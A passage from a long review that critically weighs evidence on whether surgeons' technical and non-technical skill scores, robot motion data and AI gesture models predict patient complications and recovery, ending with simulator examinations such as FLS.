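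National training programmes include far more patients, but surgeons are rarely assigned to them at random. *Laparoscopic colorectal surgery outcomes improved after national training program (LAPCO) for specialists* (Hanna, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2022) compared surgeons in the English programme with surgeons outside it. The trained surgeons' use of keyhole surgery rose by 37.8 per cent, 20.9 per cent more than the rise among the others, and their patients' outcomes improved. The comparison group helps to rule out a general improvement across England as the explanation. However, patients might have done better because more of them had keyhole instead of open surgery, even if the trained surgeons' keyhole technique was no better than their untrained colleagues'.

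A Romanian programme modelled on the English one had complications in 2.46 per cent of mentored cases, according to *Increased Rate of MIS and Improved Outcomes in Colorectal Surgery* (2026). The Illinois rate after colectomy was about 18 per cent. A gap that large probably reflects different definitions and easier patients, as well as the mentor's presence, so the Romanian rate is weak evidence of how the surgeons will do alone.

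A Dutch project may provide better evidence because it measures technique directly. *Nationwide standardization of minimally invasive right hemicolectomy for colon cancer* (2024) describes how surgeons agreed on a standard operation and developed a video tool to assess it. *Nationwide variations in the execution of minimally invasive right hemicolectomy* (Grüter, Jongsma and colleagues, 2024) reports how technique and short-term outcomes varied before training began. Repeating these measurements after training can show whether both improved, but without a comparison group the researchers will have to separate the effect of the training from other changes in Dutch care.

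A randomized trial large enough to settle the question would have to recruit surgeons nationally. Suppose 18 per cent of patients have complications, each surgeon contributes 100 patients and the intraclass correlation among patients of the same surgeon is 0.01. A trial would then need about 25 surgeons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of one-third, to 12 per cent, and about 270 surgeons to have the same chance of detecting a more plausible fall of one-tenth.

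## Technical and non-technical skill as predictors

Non-technical skill covers situation awareness, decision-making, communication, teamwork and leadership in the operating room. A surgeon who handles tissue well can still harm a patient by missing the anaesthetist's warning that blood pressure is falling, or by persisting with a keyhole operation that should have become an open one. Researchers have compared ratings of non-technical skill with patient outcomes in much the same way as ratings of technical skill, but very few have measured both in the same surgeons.

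### How observers score judgement and teamwork

The Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) system rates surgeons in four categories: situation awareness, decision-making, communication and teamwork, and leadership. Each category has several elements, which raters score as poor (1), marginal (2), acceptable (3) or good (4). Under decision-making, for example, they score how the surgeon considers options, selects and communicates a decision, and reviews it. A surgeon who meets unexpected scar tissue would score well for telling the team the options, picking one and checking ten minutes later whether it is working, but not for carrying on in silence, even if the operation went smoothly.

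Observers use Oxford NOTECHS II to rate the whole team. They score the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses separately in four similar categories, each on an eight-point scale, so a team's total can range from 12 to 96.

Both systems require an observer who can see and hear the room. Beulens, Brinkman and colleagues (2020), in *A Prospective, Observational, Multicentre Study Concerning Nontechnical Skills in Robot-assisted Radical Cystectomy*, planned to record bladder removals with three wide-angle cameras and a voice recorder for each staff member. They expected speech to matter more in robotic surgery because the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and most gestures and glances go unseen.

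Video of the operative field shows instruments and tissue, usually without sound, so it contains little direct evidence of non-technical skill. If the instruments stop moving for a minute, the surgeon may be weighing up the anatomy, waiting for a stapler or arguing with the anaesthetist. *Identifying novel indicators of non-technical skills derived from operative video annotation* (Dick, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested how much experts can infer from such video. Twelve NOTSS instructors watched silent five-minute clips from 40 appendix removals, with three instructors rating each clip. They scored only situation awareness and decision-making. Reliability between raters ranged from −0.48 to 0.65 across the four groups of instructors, and a value below zero means that they agreed no better than chance. Dick and colleagues conclude that experts can infer non-technical skill from the field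 alone, but they describe the visible cues as proxies. With agreement this poor, a field video can't replace an observer in the room.

Observers in the room have weaknesses too, because they usually know who is operating, unlike peers who rate anonymous video, and they tend to watch routine operations. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* notes that more than 70 tools for non-technical skill all depend on observation, so assessments rarely capture the emergencies in which patients are most likely to be harmed.

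### Ratings and technical errors

Mishra and colleagues (2008) observed 26 gallbladder removals, logged the surgeons' technical errors with OCHRA and rated the teams with an earlier version of NOTECHS. Surgeons with higher scores for situation awareness made fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.72. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.87 to −0.46, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the correlation. But errors could be correlated with twelve different scores, one in each of four categories for three groups of staff, and the largest of twelve correlations probably overstates the true value. Observers who see a surgeon tear the gallbladder may also give that surgeon a lower score for awareness as a result.

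Hull and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in 2012. According to AHRQ PSNet, they found strong evidence that non-technical skills affect technical performance, with fatigue and teamwork failures associated with technical error. But only six of the articles assessed several non-technical skills across a whole team, and the reviewers could not say how large the effect was. *Systematic review of team performance in minimally invasive abdominal surgery* covered 16 studies. All but one came from a single hospital, and the reviewers rated them all level 4, a low grade of evidence that includes case series and poor-quality cohort studies.

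Fecso and colleagues (2018) recorded gastric bypass operations on 56 patients, performed by one senior surgeon and three fellows. The senior surgeon and the scrub nurse showed their best non-technical behaviour just after technical errors and the events these caused. Dick and colleagues similarly found higher non-technical ratings in appendix removals among surgeons who dropped tissue more often. Raters can reward a good recovery, but a skilled surgeon may have little chance to display leadership in an uneventful operation. Non-technical ratings can therefore reflect how much went wrong as well as how good the surgeon is.

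### Ratings and patient results

Mazzocco and colleagues (2009) had observers record how often surgical teams briefed each other and shared information, then checked patients' records for the 30 days after surgery. Patients whose teams did these things less often had 4.82 times the odds of death or a complication, after adjustment for a general grade of how ill they were. The confidence interval runs from 1.30 to 17.87, so the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. The grade is also a poor guide to how difficult the operation was.

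The closest counterpart to the video studies is *A Prospective Study to Assess the Relationship Between Nontechnical Skills for Surgeons* (2024). An observer and a nurse used NOTSS to rate 45 surgeons at one American hospital during three to five operations each. The Illinois collaborative's registry had outcomes for 25 of them. Each extra NOTSS point was associated with a complication rate 5.1 percentage points lower (2.0 to 8.1), and with rates of death and return to the operating room that were each 1.1 percentage points lower.

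In the Illinois colectomy study, each extra point for technical skill was associated with only 3.1 fewer complications per 100 operations. This doesn't show that non-technical skill matters more, because a point on the technical scale isn't equivalent to a point on NOTSS. The size and precision of the NOTSS result imply a correlation of roughly −0.6 with complication rates, close to the −0.54 for technical skill. With 25 surgeons, the interval around −0.6 runs from about −0.8 to −0.3. Non-technical ratings may therefore predict complications about as well as technical ratings do, but neither study is large enough to show which predicts them better.

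All 25 surgeons worked in the same hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain the result. But the fall in deaths is hard to take at face value. About 3 per cent of the Illinois colectomy patients died, and colectomy is riskier than most general surgery, so a fall of 1.1 percentage points would be more than a third of all deaths. The nurses may also have known which colleagues' patients tended to do badly, and this could have influenced their ratings.

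Studies of measures less similar to a skill score have found associations in the same direction. Vanderbilt Health's *Patients of Unprofessional Surgeons Suffer More Complications* (2019) describes a study of 13,653 patients that used co-workers' reports of unprofessional behaviour. Complications were 14.3 per cent more frequent for surgeons with one to three reports, and 11.9 per cent more frequent for those with four or more, than for surgeons with none. If the behaviour caused the complications, one would expect more of them with more reports, which the study did not find. *Evaluating the impact of operative team familiarity* found that American heart patients had slightly lower odds of death or complications when the team had worked together before (odds ratio 0.89). However, teams in busy hospitals get to know each other sooner and may have other advantages that affect outcomes.

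Norton, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of surgical non-technical skills on clinical outcomes*, reviewed 21 studies with 251,180 operations. Better non-technical skill was associated with significantly better outcomes in nine of the 11 observational studies, but training teams in these skills improved outcomes in only three of the ten studies that tested it. The reviewers conclude that the link is established and that regulators should take account of it. They note that the 12 positive studies include 98.4 per cent of the operations. That percentage is weaker support than it appears, because large studies reach significance more easily and a few of them can supply most of the operations.

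The gap between the two kinds of study has at least two possible explanations. Observational studies may overstate the effect, for the same reasons that apply to technical scores, or the training studies may have been too small to detect it. The nine studies without a significant improvement, at least seven of them training studies, included only 4,144 operations in total, an average of about 460 each. Detecting a fall in complications from 18 to 12 per cent takes about 1,100 patients, even if they are treated as independent.

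### What a second score adds

If both kinds of skill predict complications, a hospital would want to know whether it needs both scores. The answer depends on how closely they are related. The share of the variation in complication rates that the two scores explain together is:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores' correlations with complications, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose each score correlates at −0.5 with complications, so either alone explains 25 per cent of the variation. Together they explain 38 per cent if they correlate at 0.3 with each other, but only 28 per cent if they correlate at 0.8, in which case collecting the second score adds little.

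Dick and colleagues had separate groups of surgeons rate technical and non-technical skill in the same 40 clips of appendix operations. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.29, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.55. Low agreement between the non-technical raters would have weakened the correlation, so the true correlation between the two skills may be higher.

The most direct claim that non-technical skill adds predictive value beyond technical skill comes from a video study involving 82 cardiac surgeons, cited by Likosky, Yule and colleagues (2021) in *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality*. After adjustment for technical skill, each extra NOTSS point was associated with 2.29 times the odds of a higher patient-safety score. But *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* describes the safety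 score as a rating, not a count of patients harmed, and raters who like how a surgeon runs the operating room may well rate the patient as safer.

Adjustment for technical skill can also fail when the technical score is unreliable. Suppose that only technical skill affects complications, and that true technical skill correlates at −0.5 with complications and at 0.6 with non-technical ratings. If the technical score has a reliability of 0.6, non-technical ratings will still correlate at about −0.15 with complications after adjustment. In a large study, this correlation could be statistically significant and be mistaken for an independent effect of non-technical skill.

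### The cardiac surgery study

Likosky and colleagues designed their study to compare surgeons' technical and non-technical skills with patient outcomes. They planned to record 506 coronary bypass operations by 36 surgeons at six hospitals, about 14 per surgeon. Staff would choose operating rooms at random each week, so surgeons could not pick their best video. One camera would film the surgical field and two would film the team.

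Three surgeons would rate each operation with a modified OSATS and with NOTSS. Anaesthetists, scrub nurses and perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine) would rate members of their own professions on similar scales. The raters would not be told the hospital or the team, although they might recognise some surgeons' faces or voices from the team cameras. The researchers would then compare the ratings with each surgeon's registry record for the previous two years, about 7,200 operations in all. The main outcome combines death, stroke, reoperation, deep infection of the breastbone wound, kidney failure and long periods on a ventilator.

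As of October 2026, the team does not appear to have published any comparison of the ratings with complications. Mayo Clinic's *Evaluation of Cardiac Surgical Technical Skills & Operating Team Non-Technical Practices*, which seems to describe one of the sites, is closed to new participants and lists no publications.

The number of surgeons will limit what the results can show when they appear. The protocol estimates a 98 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.85 for each standard deviation of technical skill, and it assumes enough power to detect an equal effect of non-technical skill. But the analysis of non-technical skill adjusts for technical skill, which makes the estimate less precise if the two are correlated. The chance of detecting the effect falls to about 82 per cent if the correlation is 0.7, and to about 42 per cent if it is 0.9.

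### Does poor teamwork cause technical errors?

The two skills may be linked because poor teamwork leads to errors. For example, a surgeon who hasn't told the nurse what comes next might be handed the wrong instrument, lose concentration and cut in the wrong place. *Patient Safety in the Cardiac Operating Room* describes related evidence from heart surgery, where small problems seem to add up. In one study, the average operation had 9.9 minor problems, and performance was measurably worse for every three problems above that average.

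The other account is that a difficult operation worsens both. A badly inflamed gallbladder tears easily, and it also makes the surgeon curt and the team anxious. Minor problems would pile up in such an operation even if none of them caused an error. The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| | Poor teamwork causes errors | Difficulty worsens both |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Lapses in teamwork come before errors | Both follow the difficult moment, in either order |
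| Operations of equal difficulty | The link remains | The link disappears |
| Ratings from a surgeon's other operations | Predict errors in this one | Do not, if the surgeons have similar patients |
| Better teamwork after training | Fewer errors | No change in errors |

Few studies have collected such data. Fecso and colleagues found that good behaviour followed errors, so the order of events matters. A total for the whole operation would mix the causes of an error with the response to it. *Surgeon Non-Technical Skills Track with OR Efficiency* (DuCoin, 2025) reports that, at the hospital where observers rated 45 surgeons, those with higher NOTSS scores were more likely to start the day's first operation on time. Difficulty can't easily explain this result, because unexpected scar tissue cannot delay an operation that has not begun. The scores must therefore partly reflect something about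 the surgeon or a well-organized team.

The training studies give some support to the second account. *Non-technical skills training in the operating theatre*, a meta-analysis, found that training raised teams' NOTECHS II totals by 7 points, or about 0.6 points on each of the 12 scores. Technical performance did not change, and patients' outcomes did not improve significantly. But the NOTECHS II gain comes from only three studies, and a gain that small might have little effect on errors even if poor teamwork does cause them.

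*Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG* reports a far more striking result, a 61.7 per cent fall in deaths after coronary bypass when a state introduced coaching and non-technical training. But it only compares periods before and after the programme. A study of cardiac teams with a control group is scheduled to run from June 2025 to June 2030, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2024). It will be most useful if the researchers measure technical errors as well as teamwork and patient outcomes.

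### Decisions before and after the operation

Surgeons make some of their most important decisions outside the operating room, such as whether a frail patient should have the operation and whether a fever on the third day after it calls for a scan. On this view, OSATS and NOTSS miss these decisions because both rate only what happens during the operation. The Dutch bariatric registry is consistent with this view, since hospitals accounted for more of the variation in outcomes than surgeons did. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of 52 studies of deaths after complications, is also consistent with it, since those studies often refer to communication, teamwork and calling for senior help in time.

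Supporters of ratings in the operating room can reply that rescue starts only after a complication, so both sides may be right about different outcomes. The cardiac study's main outcome combines reoperations for bleeding, deaths and long periods on a ventilator, so it cannot separate complications from failed rescue.

Decisions on the ward also make NOTSS scores harder to interpret. A surgeon who listens to the anaesthetist probably listens to the ward nurse too, so high scores could predict fewer deaths even if nothing during the operations made a difference. To test this, assessors who do not know the outcomes could use patients' records to rate the decision to operate and the response to the first sign of trouble. Researchers could then check whether NOTSS scores still predict deaths after adjusting for those ratings. They would also need records of patients whom the surgeon advised against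 surgery, because a registry of operations omits them.

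## Robot motion data and automated video scoring

Observers need hours to rate technique or teamwork in each operation, which is one reason many studies have only one video per surgeon. A surgical robot can record every movement of its instruments, and software can track instruments in ordinary video of keyhole surgery. If a computer could turn these records into a valid skill score, researchers could score every operation a surgeon does.

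The main benefit of automated scoring would be reliability. In the invented ratings used earlier, one rating of one video measured a surgeon's skill with a reliability of 0.36. A program no more accurate than that single rater would reach 0.97 if it scored 50 of the surgeon's operations and its errors were independent. But averaging would not remove an error the program repeats, such as marking down an unusual but sound way of holding the needle, just as it does not remove errors that crowd raters share.

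### What a surgical robot records

On the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, the surgeon moves two handles at a console and the robot's arms move the instruments. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (2026) describes a typical dataset. The robot records the position, orientation, speed, rotation and gripper angle of the two handles and two instruments 30 times a second. Each recording contains 76 numbers, so ten minutes produces about 1.4 million.

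Researchers reduce these numbers to kinematic metrics, which are measures computed from the movement of the instruments. Four common ones are:

path length = Σ √((xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² + (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)²)

average speed = path length ÷ total time

idle time = number of samples with speed below a threshold × time between samples

jerk score = (total time⁵ ÷ path length²) × Σ jerkᵢ² × time between samples

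Here x, y and z are the coordinates of the instrument's tip, and i numbers the samples. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a low jerk score means smooth movement. The factor in front of the sum cancels the units, which allows comparisons between movements of different size and duration.

Suppose the instrument tip moves 30 mm to the right in one second, stops for two seconds, and then moves 40 mm towards the camera in two seconds. The path length is 70 mm, the average speed is 14 mm per second and the idle time is two seconds. The end points are 50 mm apart, so the path was 1.4 times as long as a straight line between them. These metrics would be the same whether the surgeon took the detour to avoid a blood vessel and paused to check the anatomy, or had forgotten the next step.

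Smoothness is the hardest of the four to measure, because calculating jerk magnifies small errors in position. If each coordinate has a random error of 0.1 mm, then at 30 samples a second the typical error in jerk is about 12,000 mm/s³, four times the peak jerk in a smooth one-second movement of 50 mm. Researchers therefore have to filter the data first, and groups that use different filters can get different smoothness scores from the same operation.

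The robot's manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, calls such measures objective performance indicators. The urologist Michael Stifelman told Urology Times (2026) that Intuitive's platform captures more than 150 of them, including force on the tissue, camera movements and use of energy to cut or seal. In *Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy*, Liu, Shields and colleagues (2025) used idle time to follow a surgeon who was changing from keyhole to robotic gallbladder removal, and placed proficiency at 22 operations. That number is based on when the surgeon's idle time reached a certain point on a learning curve, so it does not show that patients were safer from then on.

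Motion data, like OSATS scores, contain little information about whether the surgeon cut the right structure. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which 97 per cent arose mainly because the surgeon mistook one duct for another, and 3 per cent arose from failures of technical skill.

### Tracking instruments in ordinary video

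Most keyhole surgery is done without a robot to record the instruments' positions, so software has to find the instruments in the video. Researchers usually mark the tips and joints of instruments in thousands of frames and train a neural network to find the same points in new frames. The software then links the points from frame to frame and calculates path length and speed.

An ordinary camera records only a flat projection of the movement, as *A software-based tool for video motion tracking* points out. In the example above, it would capture the 30 mm to the right but little of the 40 mm towards the lens. Zooming in makes every movement look larger, and moving the camera makes a stationary instrument appear to move. The paper's tool still distinguished experts from others by operating time, efficiency of movement and number of extreme movements, but not by speed.

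*Surgical Kinematics from Monocular Video with Learned Articulated Motion Constraints* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct instrument motion from a single camera and compares the result with the robot's records. The main test used 930 recordings, mostly of gallbladder training and operations on pigs. The researchers kept only the intervals in which the instruments were visible and moving and the tracking agreed with the robot, so accuracy is likely to be lower in unselected footage.

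### Models that copy human ratings

Researchers train a statistical model to score surgical skill by giving it many recordings labeled with either human ratings or patient outcomes, and adjusting it until its output comes close to those labels. The model may use the kinematic metrics or work directly from the video. The type of label matters most when the score is used to support a claim about patients.

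DeepSkill, which its Chinese developers presented in JAMA Surgery in August 2026, belongs to the first kind. It tracks instruments in ordinary keyhole video and computes their speed, acceleration, smoothness, efficiency and coordination. According to a Chinese news report, *研究人员推出智能手术技能评估系统* (Zhu, 2026), its scores agreed well with those of senior experts, and it distinguished levels of skill better than residents and attending physicians did. It also performed consistently on HeiChole, a public set of gallbladder videos. Zhu describes no tests against patient outcomes.

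A model trained on experts' ratings has the same limitations as the raters. If its scores correlate at 0.9 with the experts' ratings, and those ratings correlate at −0.3 with complications, its scores will correlate at about −0.27 with complications, unless they also capture something relevant that the raters missed. Training on many ratings averages out individual raters' mistakes but not mistakes they share, such as rewarding speed too much.

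Good agreement with raters can also be misleading. In *SurgSkill-Bench*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 214 one-minute clips of practice tasks with OSATS scores. The best video-only model missed the raters' average score by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale. That is surprisingly close, since the average of two whole-number ratings can only change in steps of half a point. Because the records of who appeared in which clip were incomplete, the researchers could not keep each trainee's clips together when dividing them between training and testing. The training data may therefore have included other clips of the trainees in the test set, and Dang and colleagues caution that the results do not show how well the model would score new people.

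It is also uncertain which metrics to use. *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery* found that camera control and instrument position were associated with the experts' scores among 42 participants. But the researchers warn against using their formula to predict an individual's score, because they did not test it on separate data.

### What an area under the curve means

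Most studies of prediction models report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many more false alarms a model gives as one lowers the cut-off to catch more cases. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one patient who had a complication and one who did not, and the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher risk:

AUC = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all such pairs

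An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every pair correctly, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. A tie counts as half a correct ranking.

In an invented example, motion data from robotic gallbladder operations distinguish attending surgeons from trainees with an AUC of 0.97. For predicting complications, motion data alone and clinical data alone each give an AUC of 0.72, and combining them raises it to 0.75.

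If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal spread in both groups and the cut-off catches 80 per cent of the cases, a model with an AUC of 0.97 would wrongly flag about 3 per cent of the others. The figure would be 46 per cent with an AUC of 0.75 and about 51 per cent with 0.72. Adding motion data to the clinical data would therefore spare only about five in every hundred patients a false alarm.

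A gain that small would also suggest that the two kinds of data overlap. If they contained entirely separate information, combining them should give an AUC of about 0.80 under the same assumptions. They might overlap because a difficult patient changes how the surgeon moves. But *Decoding surgical proficiency and complexity* (Shin, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) found that motion data alone were poor at predicting how complex a robotic hernia repair was, so an overlap in a real study might have another cause.

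### Predicting recovery after prostate removal

Most research on predicting outcomes has studied robotic prostate removal. The nerves that control erections run in a bundle along each side of the prostate, and the surgeon tries to peel these bundles away without stretching or burning them. Many men lose continence or erections, at least temporarily, so even a small study includes both good and bad outcomes.

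Goldenberg and colleagues (2017) compared human ratings of one surgeon's operations with patients' continence three months later and found better continence after the higher-rated operations. Because the study covered a single surgeon, differences in caseload between surgeons could not explain the link, but difficult anatomy could.

Hung, Chen and Gill (2018), in *Automated Performance Metrics and Machine Learning Algorithms to Measure Surgeon Performance*, used the robot's motion data instead of raters. According to *Navigating Now and Next*, a review of robotic prostate surgery, their best model predicted length of stay correctly for 69 of 78 patients (88.5 per cent). That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of patients had the usual stay. If 85 per cent did, predicting the usual stay for everybody would be almost as accurate. Hung's group later used a deep-learning model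 to predict continence.

The next step was to record what the surgeon was doing as well as how the instruments moved. For *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance*, Ma and colleagues (2022) divided 80 operations at two centres into 34,323 gestures, such as peeling tissue or cutting with heat. Patients were more likely to recover erections within a year if the surgeon had peeled more and used less heat. Two teams built models to predict this recovery. One team's gesture model had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for clinical data such as age. The other team's AUCs were 0.68 and 0.65.

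The published interval around the 0.77 runs from 0.73 to 0.81, which is too narrow for 80 patients. If a third of them recovered, sampling variation would give an interval from about 0.65 to 0.89, so the advantage over clinical data is uncertain. Clinical data were also at an unusual disadvantage because the gesture study included only men with good erections before surgery, with a median score of 24 out of 25. Their function before surgery varied too little to predict recovery well.

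### The Frame-to-Outcome system

People need about 90 minutes to label the gestures in one video. Li, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) automated the labeling with a system called Frame-to-Outcome, described in *End to end AI system for surgical gesture sequence recognition*. A neural network processes 16 frames at a time and estimates which of ten gestures each frame shows. A second program joins the frames into a sequence of gestures, most about two seconds long. The researchers calculate 2,484 features from this sequence, such as how long the surgeon spent peeling or how often a cut followed a peel. Another model uses these features to predict whether the patient will recover erections within a year.

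The research article covered in HospiMedica's *AI Analyzes Surgical Movements to Improve Prostatectomy Outcomes* describes 294 recordings from 23 surgeons at four centres, each showing one side of an operation. The researchers used 29 of these recordings to test only whether the system recognised gestures. Its AUC for single frames was 0.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.81), ranging from 0.92 for placing clips to 0.71 for actions by the surgeon's assistant. HospiMedica instead reports that the researchers trained the system on 294 operations and tested its predictions of outcomes on 29 more.

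Li and colleagues tested how well the model predicted recovery in 138 patients with recordings of both sides. They divided the patients into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. The model was right for 79 per cent of patients (67 to 91 per cent) with automatically labelled gestures and 75 per cent (64 to 86 per cent) with gestures labelled by people. Li and colleagues suggest that the automatic labels may be more consistent, but the difference is only five or six patients.

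These accuracies need to be compared with a baseline. If 35 per cent of the men recovered, as in a related study by the same group, predicting "no recovery" for everyone would be right for 65 per cent. The system would then have been right for about 19 more patients than this rule, but the lower end of its interval, 67 per cent, would be only two percentage points above the baseline.

The 138 patients supplied 276 of the 294 recordings, so most of their recordings must also have been used to train the gesture recogniser. Such programs usually label their training videos more accurately than new ones. Unless the researchers labelled each patient's videos with a recogniser trained only on other patients, which they do not mention, the gesture sequences from a new hospital would probably contain more errors, and the results there could be worse.

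Li and colleagues link recovery to surgically plausible features, with patients doing better after longer peeling and spreading of tissue and worse after frequent use of heat to stop bleeding. The differences they highlight are mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. Among 2,484 features tested in 138 patients, about 50 would differ between the two groups by at least 0.4 standard deviations by chance. Half of the top 50 features were the same for automatic and human labels, which is good evidence that the system recognises gestures much as people do. This overlap does little to show that the gestures affect recovery, because the same chance patterns would appear in both sets of labels.

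Case mix could also produce these links, because tissue that bleeds easily needs more heat, and cancer close to a nerve bundle may force the surgeon to cut wider.

### Related studies of the same step

Heard, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures*, added information about where each gesture took place and what it was for. They studied 147 patients, 51 of whom recovered, treated by 26 surgeons. The AUC was 0.78 with gestures alone and 0.85 with the extra information. The test set had 29 patients, of whom about ten would have recovered, so there were roughly 190 pairs of one patient who recovered and one who did not. The improvement corresponds to ranking about 14 more of those pairs correctly.

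A movement by the assistant followed by a movement of the camera was one of the patterns most strongly linked to poor recovery. This result could be useful for training the team, but it is harder to use as a score of the surgeon's skill because, as Heard and colleagues point out, the surgeon does not control the assistant's instruments.

The gesture studies agree well, but they are not independent. Heard and colleagues added 67 patients to Ma's 80. *Surgical performance metrics for 1 year patient reported outcomes after radical prostatectomy* (2025), which linked more peeling and spreading to recovery, enrolled patients over the same period, July 2016 to January 2023.

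*Computer vision for evaluating retraction of the neurovascular bundle during nerve-sparing prostatectomy* takes a narrower approach, measuring how far the surgeon stretched the nerve bundles in 1,104 pulls across 64 videos. According to *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence into Robotic Cancer Surgery*, adding these measurements raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.83. The first model already included clinical data and the number of pulls, so the comparison is useful, but 64 patients are too few to establish a gain of 0.05.

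A model can also predict outcomes from video without measuring skill. Nakamura, Sumitomo and colleagues (2023), in *Combination of deep learning and ensemble machine learning using intraoperative video images*, used three still images from each of 101 operations to predict recovery of continence. Still images show the patient's anatomy as well as the surgeon's work, so a low predicted chance of recovery would not mean that the surgeon had operated badly. An accurate prediction could still help doctors advise the patient.

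Stifelman also told Urology Times that early results from more than 100 prostate removals link some of the robot's indicators to continence and sexual function. If researchers test 150 indicators at the usual 5 per cent level, seven or eight will appear to predict each outcome by chance. The links will be more convincing if the same indicators predict recovery in new patients.

### Checking an outcome model

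The practical question is how much gestures improve predictions made from clinical data. Age alone, which hospitals know before the operation, was strongly associated with recovery in Heard and colleagues' patients. Heard and colleagues report that adding clinical data to their full gesture model left the AUC at 0.85, so clinical data added little to gestures. Measuring how much gestures add to clinical data requires the result for clinical data alone in the same test patients.

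Surgeons in the test set should not also be in the training set. Suppose two surgeons each operate on 50 men, of whom 30 recover under one surgeon and ten under the other. A model that predicted recovery only by recognising the surgeon from camera habits would have an AUC of 0.71 for these 100 patients, but it would be useless for a third surgeon's patients. When Li and colleagues tested gesture recognition, they split their recordings without keeping surgeons apart, so even the two sides of one operation could fall into different sets. Neither they nor Heard and colleagues mention separating surgeons when predicting recovery.

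Testing a model on surgeons excluded from its training data is not enough if the dataset has very few surgeons. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.9 per cent accuracy in telling novices, intermediates and experts apart when tested this way. But the recordings come from JIGSAWS, a public dataset of practice tasks by eight surgeons, only two of them experts. When one expert is in the test set, the training data include only one expert.

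Testing a model at a second hospital can reveal problems that a random split hides, such as reliance on one hospital's camera or choice of instruments. Li and colleagues found that their gesture recogniser still had an AUC of 0.70 when trained on about 24 videos, which they take to suggest that it could work at new sites with little data. But the test videos came from the same four centres as the training videos. Their data would allow them to train on three centres and test on the fourth, which would be more informative.

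Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match what happens. Among patients given a 30 per cent chance of recovery, about 30 per cent should recover. The AUC does not test this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. Suppose a model developed at a hospital where 35 per cent of men recover is adopted by a second hospital, where patients are younger and 60 per cent recover. The model may rank the new patients well but will predict too few recoveries. If the second hospital compares its surgeons' results with these predictions, nearly all the surgeons will look excellent.

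The number of events limits all of these checks. Heard and colleagues recorded 51 recoveries among 147 patients, but leaks follow only about 6 per cent of keyhole colon operations, so a study of leaks would need about 800 operations to have as many events. Labelling the gestures by hand takes 90 minutes for each video of the prostate step. At that rate, 800 videos would take 1,200 hours, and longer videos would take more. Frame-to-Outcome needs about 11 minutes of computing for a 20-minute video, so a system like it could make studies of that size practical.

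## Simulator examination scores and later operating

Ratings of real operations come too late for an examining board that has to decide whether a trainee is ready to operate. A simulator examination gives a score earlier and tests everyone under the same conditions, but the board has to assume that trainees who do well on the simulator also do well with patients.

Brydges and colleagues (2015) pooled 33 studies, with 1,203 participants, in which researchers scored health professionals on a simulator and also measured the same people's work with patients. Most of the studies involved doctors in training. A positive correlation means that people with better simulator scores also did better with patients.

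| Measured in practice | Studies | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Time taken | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| Patient outcomes | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

Brydges and colleagues concluded that well-supported simulator assessments might replace assessments at work for some procedural skills. Three of the tools they reviewed had large pooled correlations, but a correlation of 0.51 is too low for that purpose. If both measures follow a bell curve, only about half of the people in the lowest quarter on the simulator would also be in the lowest quarter in practice.

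Their search ended in February 2013, and no newer meta-analysis appears to have updated the figures. Later reviews of simulation have mostly been about whether training works.

### Why the correlation is lower for patient outcomes

Simulator skill may matter less for patients' recovery than for operating performance. But patient outcomes are also noisier than ratings of behaviour, which weakens their correlation with simulator scores.

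Dividing each correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability, as before, shows how much noise could contribute to the gap between 0.51 for ratings of behaviour and 0.24 for patient outcomes. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the patient outcomes 0.29, the value calculated earlier for complication rates over 66 operations, the corrected correlations are 0.57 and 0.45, so noise accounts for more than half of the gap. If the patient outcomes also had a reliability of 0.8, their corrected correlation would be only 0.27, and noise would explain none of the gap.

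Chance may also have widened the gap. The interval around 0.24 is as wide as that expected from a single study of about 58 people. If the two sets of studies were independent, the difference between 0.51 and 0.24 would have a P value of about 0.04. The studies also used different simulators and procedures, so a fairer comparison would measure behaviour and patient outcomes in the same people.

### What the FLS examination measures

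The best-known simulator examination in surgery is Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS). According to the FLS Program, it consists of a multiple-choice test of knowledge and judgement, followed by a manual test with five tasks in a box trainer. The tasks come from McGill University in Montreal. *Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery* (Fried, Feldman and colleagues, 2004) describes how five experienced surgeons watched recordings of four keyhole operations, listed how the operations differed from open surgery, and designed exercises around the differences.

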